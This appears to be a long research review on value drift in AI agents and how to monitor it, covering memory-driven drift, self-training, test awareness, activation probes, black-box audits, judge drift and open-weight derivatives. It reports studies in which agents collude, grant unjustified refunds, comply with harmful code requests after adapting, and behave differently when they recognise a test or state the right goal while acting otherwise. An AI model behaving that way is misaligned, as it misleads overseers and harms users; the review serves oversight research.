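Companies make this kind of handover whenever they upgrade an agent's model but keep the agent's files. If the insurer's old model had started treating honest customers as suspect, a better model might do the same after reading the case history. An upgrade can therefore carry over old drift as well as introduce new changes.

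Menon and colleagues also tested an agent in a simulated emergency room, where it was instructed to put insured patients first but faced pressure to go by medical need. They found that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting. In this test, an agent "drifts" by putting the sickest patients first, so the score doesn't show whether departing from the assigned goal is bad. Both studies also concern assigned goals, and Arike and colleagues say that priorities a model acquired in training might behave differently.

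### Learning from what worked

An agent that keeps a record of its successes can drift without any outside pressure, because it may learn the wrong lesson from them. *Alignment Tipping Process*, by Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), examines this by giving agents a growing history of their past choices and rewards. The weights stay fixed, so the change comes entirely from the context.

In one test, an agent could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone or with a coding tool, which used more resources. The experimenters gave it up to five easy problems that didn't need the tool, then difficult ones that often did. One agent was a small Qwen model they had trained to use the tool appropriately. After five easy problems, it used the tool on only 17% of the difficult ones, down from 57%, and its accuracy fell from 59% to 45%. This shows a change in working strategy, but it is weak evidence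 of a change in values.

In a second test, which came closer to misconduct, eight agents chose at the same time whether to collude, and collusion succeeded only if enough of them took part. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes encouraged the other agents to join, and collusion spread even among models that the experimenters had trained not to collude. In one run with a threshold of four, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero.

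The third test was a negotiation in which each agent had instructions to push a number up or down. Violations became more common over six rounds for most models, but stayed low for the one the experimenters had trained to keep to its role. This result fits poorly with their general claim that such training offers only limited protection. They also counted a proposal to leave the number unchanged as a violation, though it might be a sensible concession in an ordinary negotiation.

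In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software tasks for three rounds and wrote down strategies. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the tasks, and 54.4% afterward with the strategies in its context.

They also gave seven models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, written so that a shortcut had usually earned good feedback. In one case, where earlier patients had rated the agent highly for reassurance, it suggested that a person with a gunshot wound take deep breaths. The models made no unsafe choices without the records. GPT-5 did best when given them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst.

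Shao and colleagues then tried simple corrections. To counter the effects of memory, they told the agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decision. They also tested an agent that had reorganised its own workflow to perform better on coding tasks. It now generated three answers and combined them, but tended to favour the most detailed answer even when that was the most harmful. To correct this, they told the agent to consider safety when combining answers.

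| Measure | Before | After adapting | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with notes: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent with notes: attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Models with records of past cases: unsafe choices (average) | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Agent with new workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Agent with new workflow: attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

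Every correction helped, but none restored the original level of safety. The experimenters designed the records of past cases to mislead, so the third row shows that agents can learn bad lessons, but not how often they would. Shao and colleagues also found that agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases. There is no earlier measurement to compare that figure with, so it is evidence of a weakness but not of drift.

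In one of their tests, an agent handled simulated customer-service cases for 100 rounds, and the experimenters gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its answers remained stable until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A monitor that tested the agent only at round 50 would have missed this change.

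### Comparing agents that learn with agents that don't

A decline over time could have a cause other than learning, such as harder tasks. To separate the effect of learning, *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared each agent that could update itself with a matching agent that couldn't. The agents worked as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to the user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. Each learning agent could rewrite one part of its system, either its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. The models were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, and their weights never changed.

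An agent first did a series of ordinary tasks that rewarded efficiency or completeness. The experimenters then switched off its ability to update and gave it new tasks in which the same habits could cause harm. For example, an agent that had learned to combine a user's records for a medical appointment might later disclose too much to an employer. One agent had written a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

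The learning agents completed 47.2% of the final tasks, compared with 35.7% for the other agents. But the learning agents also committed safety failures in 316 of 720 tests, while the other agents committed none. These failures included breaching privacy, inventing facts and acting without the required permission. The tests did not cover politics.

The contrast between 316 and zero is partly a result of the study's design. Das and colleagues began with safety tasks that the agent without updates had completed safely, then repeatedly revised them to find failures that only the learning agent would make. They say the cases they found are not necessarily representative.

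Counting every version of the tasks that they tried gives a fairer comparison. The learning agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32%, and the others failed in 833, or 24%. Learning seems to have made failures about a third more common. In 514 cases only the learning agent failed. In 242 only the other one did, either because of what the learning agent had learned or by luck. These figures still come from a search for one kind of failure, so the rate in ordinary use could be lower.

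### Why drift may become harder to see

More capable models often drifted less in these experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the steadiest of the older investment agents, and GPT-5.1 was the steadiest of the newer ones. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was the worst of the seven models that Shao and colleagues tested with misleading records. Even if more capable agents drift less, any remaining drift may be harder to find.

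Arike and colleagues concluded from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low scores that their simulation was too simple to measure drift reliably in such models, and advised against using it to compare future ones. A later experiment supports this conclusion: models that passed the original test failed when they inherited another agent's history. A score of zero can therefore mean that the agent is stable or that the test is no longer hard enough to reveal drift.

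Asking an agent about its goal may also become less informative with newer models. In the older investment experiment, agents that drifted more were also more likely to state the wrong goal when asked. But several of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested identified the right goal and still held the wrong shares, so an auditor who relied on their statements would have missed the problem.

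Reading an agent's reasoning has similar limits. Das and colleagues trained a monitor to detect risky steps in the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It prevented about 90% of the harm when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when the agent had changed its tools, because the reasoning could look harmless even when the tool's code was at fault. The researchers could not analyse Grok 4.3 this way because its developer encrypts the full reasoning.

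Long-lived memory also makes agents harder to test before release. A developer can test a new agent in thousands of invented situations, but it can't easily invent the notes that the agent will have accumulated after six months with one company. Those notes will refer to each other and to real events, and they will differ from customer to customer. Someone would have to test the agents again with the memories they have accumulated.

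### When learning changes the weights

An operator can delete a troublesome note, but nobody knows how to remove a lesson from the weights reliably.

Shao and colleagues tested models that train themselves. In one method, called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns from solving them. All the models they tested became less safe after this self-training, although the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps, unlike the sudden collapse of the customer-service agent. Another model, which learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, lost its caution about phishing websites. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

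These were mostly small open-weight models in a laboratory. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if widely used commercial models learned continuously from their users. At present, commercial models' weights stay fixed between updates, so a test of them remains informative until the next update.

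Suppose a coding assistant updates its weights after each conversation according to whether the user was satisfied. Some users protest when it refuses a request, and most of them are legitimate programmers in a hurry. The assistant learns that giving in usually satisfies people, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, though nobody has attacked it or chosen to make it less safe. Its safety training is encoded in the same weights that change as it learns, so new learning can overwrite that training. After six months, the report written before its release no longer describes it accurately.

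How quickly the report would go out of date depends on how much the system can change. A developer could limit the size of each update, or reject any update after which the model fails a set of safety tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes something similar: a limit on how far a model may move from the tested version, with a new evaluation whenever it exceeds that limit. The Initiative would also require a log of what the model has learned, but says that none of these ideas is fully developed. In January 2026, it judged that continual learning at scale was still fairly far off for frontier models.

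A model that learns from every interaction would also learn from the tests, so testing it more often might make it better at passing them without making it any safer. A developer could avoid this by switching off learning during each test, as Das and colleagues did with their agents, but an outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation to do the same.

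## How can a change in values be measured?

A monitor can check whether a system's values have changed by asking it questions, giving it tasks in which priorities conflict, or measuring what happens inside the model while it answers. The monitor detects drift by comparing two measurements, so it has to take both in the same way. Each method can miss a real change or falsely indicate one.

### Questions about attitudes

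Someone monitoring a model might ask it to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly it agrees that the government should reduce differences in income. The answers show the positions the model states when asked. Anyone who can use the model can do this, and a thousand answers cost little.

A model's answers depend partly on how a question is worded. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* tested this at temperature zero, a setting that should make a model pick the most likely next word every time. When GPT-4o mini received the same prompt repeatedly, the number of different answers was 24% of the number of runs. With synonyms and other small changes to the prompt, the figure rose to 57%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 9% and 27%. Many of these answers probably differed only in phrasing, so they don't show that either model changed its position. But a monitor who rewords a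 question between January and July adds variation unrelated to time.

The answer options matter too. If a questionnaire offers only "agree" and "disagree", a model has to take a side even where it would have set out both sides in its own words. A slight change in its leaning can then flip its answer. Free answers avoid this, but someone has to decide how to score a hedge. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked two small open-weight models whether they would take resources or influence that their task didn't require. Only a clear refusal counted as the aligned answer, so a hedge counted the same as a yes. Under that rule, a model that only becomes more cautious appears less aligned. This is a practical problem because several commercial models have started to hedge more. The required format can also affect the answers. Kaplan cites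 a 2025 study by Dickson in which misaligned answers were twice as common when models had to reply in a structured data format.

A monitor can reduce these problems by asking each question in both forced-choice and open-ended forms, and by counting hedges and refusals separately from opinions.

An overall score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan trained one of the models on subtly harmful medical advice and then tested seven of its dispositions. The average score fell by 2.6 percentage points, which was within the noise, but the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points. A later test with new questions confirmed a fall of about 12 points.

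The most serious weakness is that what a model says can differ from what it does. A model describes itself using the same weights that may have changed, so its description is not independent evidence. In the investment experiment with inherited histories, for example, several models named the right goal while holding the wrong shares. Kaplan also describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked aligned in chat tests, and a monitor who relied on those tests would have concluded that it had recovered, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

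### Choices inside tasks

The insurer can give its claims agent test claims in which speed and fraud prevention conflict, and record what it decides. It can also vary one detail at a time, such as the customer's name, as Facchini did with startup founders. These tests show which priorities the agent acts on, including ones it would never state.

They also require more access, because the tester needs the agent's instructions, tools and notes as well as the model. The insurer can copy its own agent, disconnect the copy from the payment tool and discard it afterwards, so that the test leaves nothing in the working agent's memory. An outside auditor needs the insurer's cooperation to do this, even if the model has open weights.

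A choice can have several explanations. An agent that pays a claim without a receipt may be putting speed first, or it may not have noticed that the receipt was missing. The insurer therefore needs some control claims that test only whether the agent notices a missing receipt. It also has to make clear who has authority. Kaplan reviewed every question for this. For instance, an instruction to shut down had to come from the operator in the system's instructions and not from a user who merely claimed to be in charge, because refusing such a user might show good judgement.

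Realistic tasks are also slow and expensive. An agent may need fifty steps to settle one claim, so testers usually run fewer tasks than questions and can detect only larger changes. The agent may also suspect that the testers made up the task.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may behave worse because it concludes that nothing real is at stake. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It asked each model to sort 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

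The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same company's older models. Li and colleagues report that in 2025 Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the transcripts and the questions about them differed. But the 0.95 suggests that giving an agent a task won't disguise the test.

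These scores show what models can do when someone asks them directly. How often they think about it unprompted is a separate question, and one source of evidence is the reasoning that some models write out before they answer:

- In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in one set of tests.
- Anthropic reported that for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training.
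- In 2026 Kaplan found such remarks on 11% to 15% of questions for Qwen3.5-9B and the versions of it that had further medical training.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it examined distinguished internally between evaluation and real use.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Kaplan found no relation between how test-like a question looked and how much the answers to it drifted. Remarks about testing were most common, at 75%, in a condition that produced no drift. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal activity associated with recognising tests, and its safety-related behaviour changed. One outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because the model so often said that it was being evaluated,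 a case Kaplan traces to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

Drift is particularly hard to measure when a model's ability to recognize tests changes between two measurements. If a new version recognizes the January questions as a test more often than the old one did, its answers may improve while its conduct at work stays the same. The monitor should therefore measure recognition in every wave. Using real cases may also help. The insurer could mix claims that its staff settled last year with today's, which would look much less like a test. Kaplan recommends drawing questions unpredictably from real use, but has not tested whether this works.

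### Measuring activations

A model converts each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations, which it recalculates in a series of layers. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They have found that some traits correspond roughly to a direction in that space, and that a model's activations lie further along that direction when it shows more of the trait.

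In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues called such directions persona vectors. As Kaplan summarises the method, researchers collect responses that show a trait and responses that don't, and find the direction that separates the model's activations for the two sets. They can then track how far a model moves along that direction during further training.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to find one direction that distinguishes a model's usual helpful manner from all the other characters it can play. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and proceeded as follows:

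1. They listed 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost, and wrote five instructions for each.
2. They had the model answer 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model checked whether it had really taken on the role, and they discarded the answers where it hadn't.
3. They averaged the activations from a middle layer over the remaining answers, to get one point for each role.
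4. They did the same for answers in which the model behaved normally.
5. They subtracted the average of the role points from the normal point. The result is the assistant axis.

The researchers track the model by measuring how far along the axis its activations lie for each new response. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (5, 2) in normal behaviour and (1, 2) in other roles. The averages differ only in the first number, so the axis runs along that number and the second doesn't affect the score. A response at (2, 6) scores 2, which is close to the role-playing end.

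Lu and colleagues tracked this score through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the normal end when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it when users described emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message and hardly at all on its previous position. The researchers call movement away from the normal end persona drift. It isn't value drift, because it need not outlast the conversation.

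The score also predicted behavior only moderately well. When the researchers gave a model a role and then made a harmful request, the correlation between its position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The demon role produced more harmful answers than the angel role, although both lie about equally far from the assistant. The axis can show that a model has left its usual role but not which values it has adopted, and Lu and colleagues did not try to measure ideology with it.

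Anyone who runs an open-weight model can measure its activations. For a closed model, only the developer can measure them, unless it gives an auditor access.

Kaplan's main experiment shows what this access can add. Kaplan further trained the two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Each version then answered unrelated questions about self-interest. Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, so Kaplan tested it with reasoning on and off. Kaplan also measured Qwen's activations along a direction for power-seeking, using code by Nghiem and colleagues. The table shows how far Qwen moved from a version trained only on correct advice. The last column is a percentage of the shift in the fully harmful version.

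| Harmful share of training | Change in aligned answers, reasoning on | Change in aligned answers, reasoning off | Shift in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | −5 points | 20% |
| 50% | −1 point | −15 points | 49% |
| 75% | −1 point | −30 points | 71% |
| 90% | −9 points | −36 points | 94% |
| 100% | −12 points | −43 points | 100% |

With reasoning on, a model whose training was three-quarters harmful looked the same as one trained on good advice. The change was visible in the model's activations, and also in its answers when reasoning was switched off. An outsider can run the second test without access to the weights if the provider offers the setting. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so testers who leave it on may learn little about the system that operators actually run.

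Kaplan's explanation is tentative. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training a chance to take effect. The experiment used two small models and deliberate training, and its questions were about misalignment, not politics. Nobody knows whether reasoning hides drift as thoroughly in larger models.

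Measuring activations can also produce false alarms. Training on correct advice did not make the model's answers more self-interested, but it shifted the power-seeking measurement about twice as much as the further shift from harmful content. Training the model again on identical data, with only the random starting point changed, shifted some measurements by about 20% of the full effect. A shift in activations therefore shows that something about the model has changed. To learn whether the change is harmful, a monitor needs to compare the model with one that had similar but harmless training.

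### A black-box test for ideological change

Outsiders usually have only a chatbot's answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way to detect from answers alone whether a provider has steered a chatbot towards an ideology. They adapted a method that Levin and colleagues had designed to tell whether two services use the same hidden instructions. It compares two sets of answers to the same questions, one from an earlier date and one from a later date:

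1. The auditor chooses open questions on a topic. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five for each experiment, for example about the role of religious leaders in a crisis.
2. The auditor puts each question to the chatbot several times on the first date, and again on the second.
3. A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers, as in the election study by Cen and colleagues. The auditor averages the lists for each date and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower if they don't.
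4. The auditor then mixes the answers from both dates, question by question, deals them at random into two piles and compares the piles in the same way. Many repetitions show how similar two sets are when the date makes no difference.
5. If fewer than 5% of the random deals produce averages as dissimilar as the real ones, the auditor concludes that the answers have changed.

Suppose an auditor collects ten answers to each of five questions in January and again in July, then randomly shuffles the dates among the answers to each question 1,000 times. If only 12 of the shuffles separate the answers as much as the real dates do, the p-value is 0.012 and the test flags a change. The auditor shuffles within each question because answers about school prayer naturally differ from answers about pandemics, and mixing them would hide the difference between January and July.

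Kröger and Barkett simulated a provider's change by collecting one set of answers under neutral instructions and another under biased ones. For some pairs of sets, they used the same instructions for both to count false alarms.

| Change to the instructions | Models | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A religious outlook | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
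| Sympathy with a conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| A conservative Christian outlook, added to Grok's real instructions | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The conspiracy result is the most impressive, because the models were instructed not to mention the theory and the questions were about general politics. A reader could easily miss such a change. In one of the paper's examples, a neutral model lists both sides' arguments about abortion, while a steered one talks about protecting the vulnerable and supporting mothers, and each answer seems reasonable by itself.

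The test missed ten of the 454 changes, but a more important limitation is that the experiments only changed the model's instructions. They didn't test changes from retraining, web search or months of ordinary updates. Most of the instruction changes were also blunt, such as telling the model that it was a Christian. The Grok result rests on a single rewritten set of instructions. Kröger and Barkett also don't report how many answers they collected per question, so it is hard to say how small a change the test could detect.

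An alarm also doesn't show what has changed. Levin and colleagues found that even spelling mistakes in the instructions could trigger the test. Making a chatbot more concise might also trigger it, without changing any of the chatbot's political positions. Someone still has to read the answers, or score them for political direction, before calling the change ideological.

Relying on averages can also hide changes. If a chatbot that used to give moderate answers starts to give strongly left-wing answers half the time and strongly right-wing answers the other half, the average may barely move. A change on one question can go unnoticed when it is averaged with four questions whose answers stayed the same.

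### How many answers are enough?

The number of answers a monitor needs depends on the size of the change it wants to detect. For two waves of n answers each, a standard approximation is:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d is Cohen's d for the difference between the two waves. The value z₁ limits false alarms, and is 1.96 for a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed. The value z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a real change of size d, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

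To detect a change of d = 0.6, the largest effect in the experiment on repetitive work, a monitor needs 44 answers in each wave, since (2 × 2.8²) / 0.6² is about 43.6. With 20 answers in each wave, the middle of the 15 to 25 repeats that some practical advice recommends, it can reliably detect only changes of about 0.89 or larger. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many answers, so d = 0.3 would take 175 in each wave.

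Suppose the monitor asks 200 questions every week and tests each one separately. Even if nothing has changed, 5% of the tests, or about ten a week, will raise an alarm. Someone who wants to show that a chatbot has moved left or right can pick a suitable example from these ten. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. The threshold for each question falls to 0.025%, which raises z₁ to about 3.66. The monitor then needs about 113 answers per question, or 22,600 a week instead of 8,800.

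Fewer answers are needed if the questions are grouped into ten topics in advance and only the topics are tested. Each topic then needs about 74 answers, or 740 in all, but a change confined to one question may go unnoticed. The correction also covers only a single week, so a year of weekly tests should still produce two or three weeks with a false alarm.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, so repeating one wording can't replace varying it. More repeats measure the model's response to that wording more precisely, but they don't show whether the change extends to other wordings of the same question.

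Imagine that a model's answers on redistribution have shifted, but by different amounts for different wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Repeated answers to the same wording have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the monitor uses w wordings and asks each of them r times per wave, the variance of the measured change is:

0.3²/w + 2/(w × r)

With one wording and 44 repeats, the standard error (the square root of this variance) is 0.37 points. Increasing the repeats to 1,000 lowers it only to 0.30, but spreading the original 44 answers over 11 wordings, with four repeats each, lowers it to 0.23. The monitor should use the same 11 wordings in both waves, so that only the model changes.

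Even different wordings of one question are not fully independent. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest with six wordings each, and found that the similarity between wordings made the variance up to three times what it would be for independent answers. At three times the variance, the 44 answers in the example would become 132. Kaplan therefore counts questions, not wordings, when calculating uncertainty, and points out that a well-known misalignment test with eight questions has only eight independent units, however many answers it collects.

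Detecting a change in rare behaviour takes far more data. To tell a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power, a tester needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version of the model.

Before relying on any of these figures, a monitor can measure an unchanged model twice to see how much the results vary. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model, training and settings, and the two measurements of self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A report of "no change" should also give the largest change the test could have missed. For example, the data ruled out a change of more than about 3 points in either direction only for the version of Qwen with three-quarters harmful training and reasoning on.

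### When the judge changes

Nobody can read 22,600 answers a week, so monitors usually have another language model score them. Developers do the same in their own tests of political bias. If the provider updates the scoring model, the scores can change even though the system being tested has not.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the judge itself has changed. People first score a fixed set of answers, called anchors. The current judge then rescores these anchors at regular intervals, mixed in with new material. Because the anchors and the human scores never change, any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

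Li also addresses false alarms from constant checking. In Li's experiments, the common practice of running an ordinary significance test each time a new score arrives raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, each time the judge rescores an anchor, that the gap has changed. If the gap hasn't changed, the stake stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it will ever reach 20 is at most 5%. The monitor can therefore check after every score and raise an alarm at 20 while keeping the total risk of a false alarm within that limit. Tracking several kinds of score at once requires a higher threshold.

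When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test. When Li made the judge's instructions stricter, the method identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs. These experiments concerned the quality of answers, not their values. The method also attributes the change to the judge whenever both alarms go off close together in time, so a real change in the system could go unnoticed until someone fixes the judge.

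The surest way to avoid the problem of judge updates is to download an open-weight model and keep using the same copy with the same instructions. A dated version of a closed model is less certain to stay the same, since Facchini's audit found different results from one such version a year apart. The judge doesn't have to be perfect, or more capable than the model it scores. Kaplan argues that if the judge makes the same mistakes before and after a change, those mistakes cancel out, unless the judge can't detect any of the change. In Kaplan's tests, the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons, so adding questions would have improved precision more than using a better judge.

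But *PromptOps* (2026) points out that even a frozen judge may stop agreeing with people when the material it scores changes. A judge frozen in January may misread answers about a political dispute that began in June, or miss that a phrase has since become a party slogan. Li's anchors can't reveal this, because they date from January too. The monitor therefore also needs people to score a sample of recent answers.

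The monitor will eventually have to replace the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends first testing the new judge on a fixed set of familiar answers, because it can differ from the old one in three ways. If the new judge scores everything a little higher or lower, the monitor can correct for the difference. If it ranks the answers differently, no correction will work and the monitor has to rescore the old answers, which is possible only if it has kept every answer in full and not just the scores. If the new judge can't tell good answers from bad ones, the monitor shouldn't use it.

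A monitor can also check its own procedure by putting the same questions to an archived, unchanged open-weight model in every wave. Any lasting change in that model's scores must come from the judge, the server or some other part of the procedure. Kaplan included the original model in every session for this reason, and found that its scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Keeping the model as well as its old answers also lets the monitor ask it new questions later.

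## What can be monitored once a model's weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep an exact copy and test it for as long as they like, which makes the published model easier to monitor than a closed one. Modified versions of it are much harder to monitor, because nobody can see everywhere the model is running or everything people have changed in it.

### What the developer loses

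The developer of a closed model handles every request, so it can look for misuse, suspend a customer or withdraw a version that behaves badly. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It could take down its own page, but the copies people had already downloaded would still work.

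The developer also loses control over changes to the model. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the provider of a closed model can correct a fault for all its customers at once, whereas each operator of an open-weight model has to decide to install the corrected version. Operators can also switch off any filter that came with the weights. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, wrote the framework together.

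Tests of an original model don't cover its derivatives, because further training can weaken the model's safety training even when the data is ordinary and nobody intends harm. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to test a range of possible variants before release, including versions in which they have tried to undo their own safeguards. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, and only OpenAI's described such tests, though other developers may have run them without mentioning it. OpenAI's tests concerned biological and cyber misuse, so they don't show how a derivative's political answers or priorities at work might change.

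Tse and colleagues note that providers of closed models also have a narrow view of what their customers do, and that customers who pay to retrain a closed model can weaken its safeguards. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can delay the loss of control, as Z.AI did by letting vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first. But a developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, while one that keeps them private can still publish them later.

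### How many derivatives are there?

Nobody has a full count of models, because people don't have to publish the ones they make. The best public records come from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) analysed downloads from the site between June 2020 and August 2025. Of the 1.88 million models on the site, 851,000 had at least 200 downloads each, and together they accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. These figures cover both original models and derivatives, and include image and speech models as well as language models.

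Longpre and colleagues found a growing number of intermediaries who compress, adapt or repackage other people's models. Among models created in the last year of the data, those from unaffiliated individuals accounted for 34% of downloads, compared with 17% for Chinese organisations and 16% for American ones. Many people therefore get their model from someone other than the company that trained the original. They also know less about how their model was trained, as models with disclosed training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

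Downloads are only a rough measure of use. Some software automatically fetches old models repeatedly without anyone using them, so Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day. Downloads can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and serve it to a million people.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a closer count of one group of derivatives, models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 3,471 such models appeared on Hugging Face. The site also held 8,164 compressed copies of them, 547 merges with other models and 178 related datasets, for a total of 12,360 repositories. About 89 new models of this kind appeared each month until late 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

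At least 1,055 accounts produced these models, and most published only one. But three accounts made 52% of the copies. If Hugging Face removes an original, the copies remain available from other accounts and on other sites. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended stripped models. It classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

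These counts are approximate. 10a Labs searched mainly by keyword and had GPT-5 sort the results, so it probably missed stripped models with innocuous names. The counts also cover only models that no longer refuse dangerous requests. That change is important, but such a model may still answer questions about taxation the same way the original did.

### What an exact copy makes possible

A customer of a closed model can't be sure that a dated version has stayed the same, as Facchini's audit of GPT-4.1 showed. Anyone who downloads a model can check by computing a hash, a short code that depends on every number in the file. If the hash is the same a year later, the weights haven't changed. Two laboratories can also compare hashes to confirm that they tested the same model.

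Researchers can also still test old versions. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three successive DeepSeek models: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It was published by NIST, the US national standards agency, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models for the government. The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, used data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai to describe R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most strictly controlled version up to that time. Anyone who doubts this can download the versions and compare them again with new questions.

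Besides measuring activations, outsiders with the weights can choose the settings and instructions under which the model runs. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself on cloud processors and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly. Testers who depend on someone else's service have less freedom. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before the date by which Moonshot AI planned to release the model's weights. The two organizations ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

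In practice, not everyone can use this access. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, and a compressed copy that fits on a cheaper machine may behave differently from the original. According to Casper and colleagues, some developers also obstruct good-faith safety testing through legal terms or technical barriers.

### Do results carry over to the next release?

Developers often publish open-weight models in a named line, such as Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and a buyer may assume that a test of one applies to the next. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on three successive generations from each of four lines: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. This was possible because all 12 models were still available. Each model answered 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and refusals, in three prompt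 formats.

The drift on each benchmark is the newer model's score minus the older one's. Four model lines, five benchmarks and two changes of generation per line gave 40 differences, which averaged 8.0 percentage points in absolute value.

Some of this difference would occur by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers pooled the results of each line's three generations, as if all three were the same model, and simulated new scores from the pooled results 5,000 times. The average difference in the simulations was 2.2 points, and the actual average difference was 3.6 times as large.

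Almost half of the changes from older to newer models were for the worse. From Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, the truthfulness score fell from 51% to 25%, and the score on one test of social bias, where higher is better, fell from 65% to 43%. Gemma's score on the same test rose from 30% to 65% between its second and third generations.

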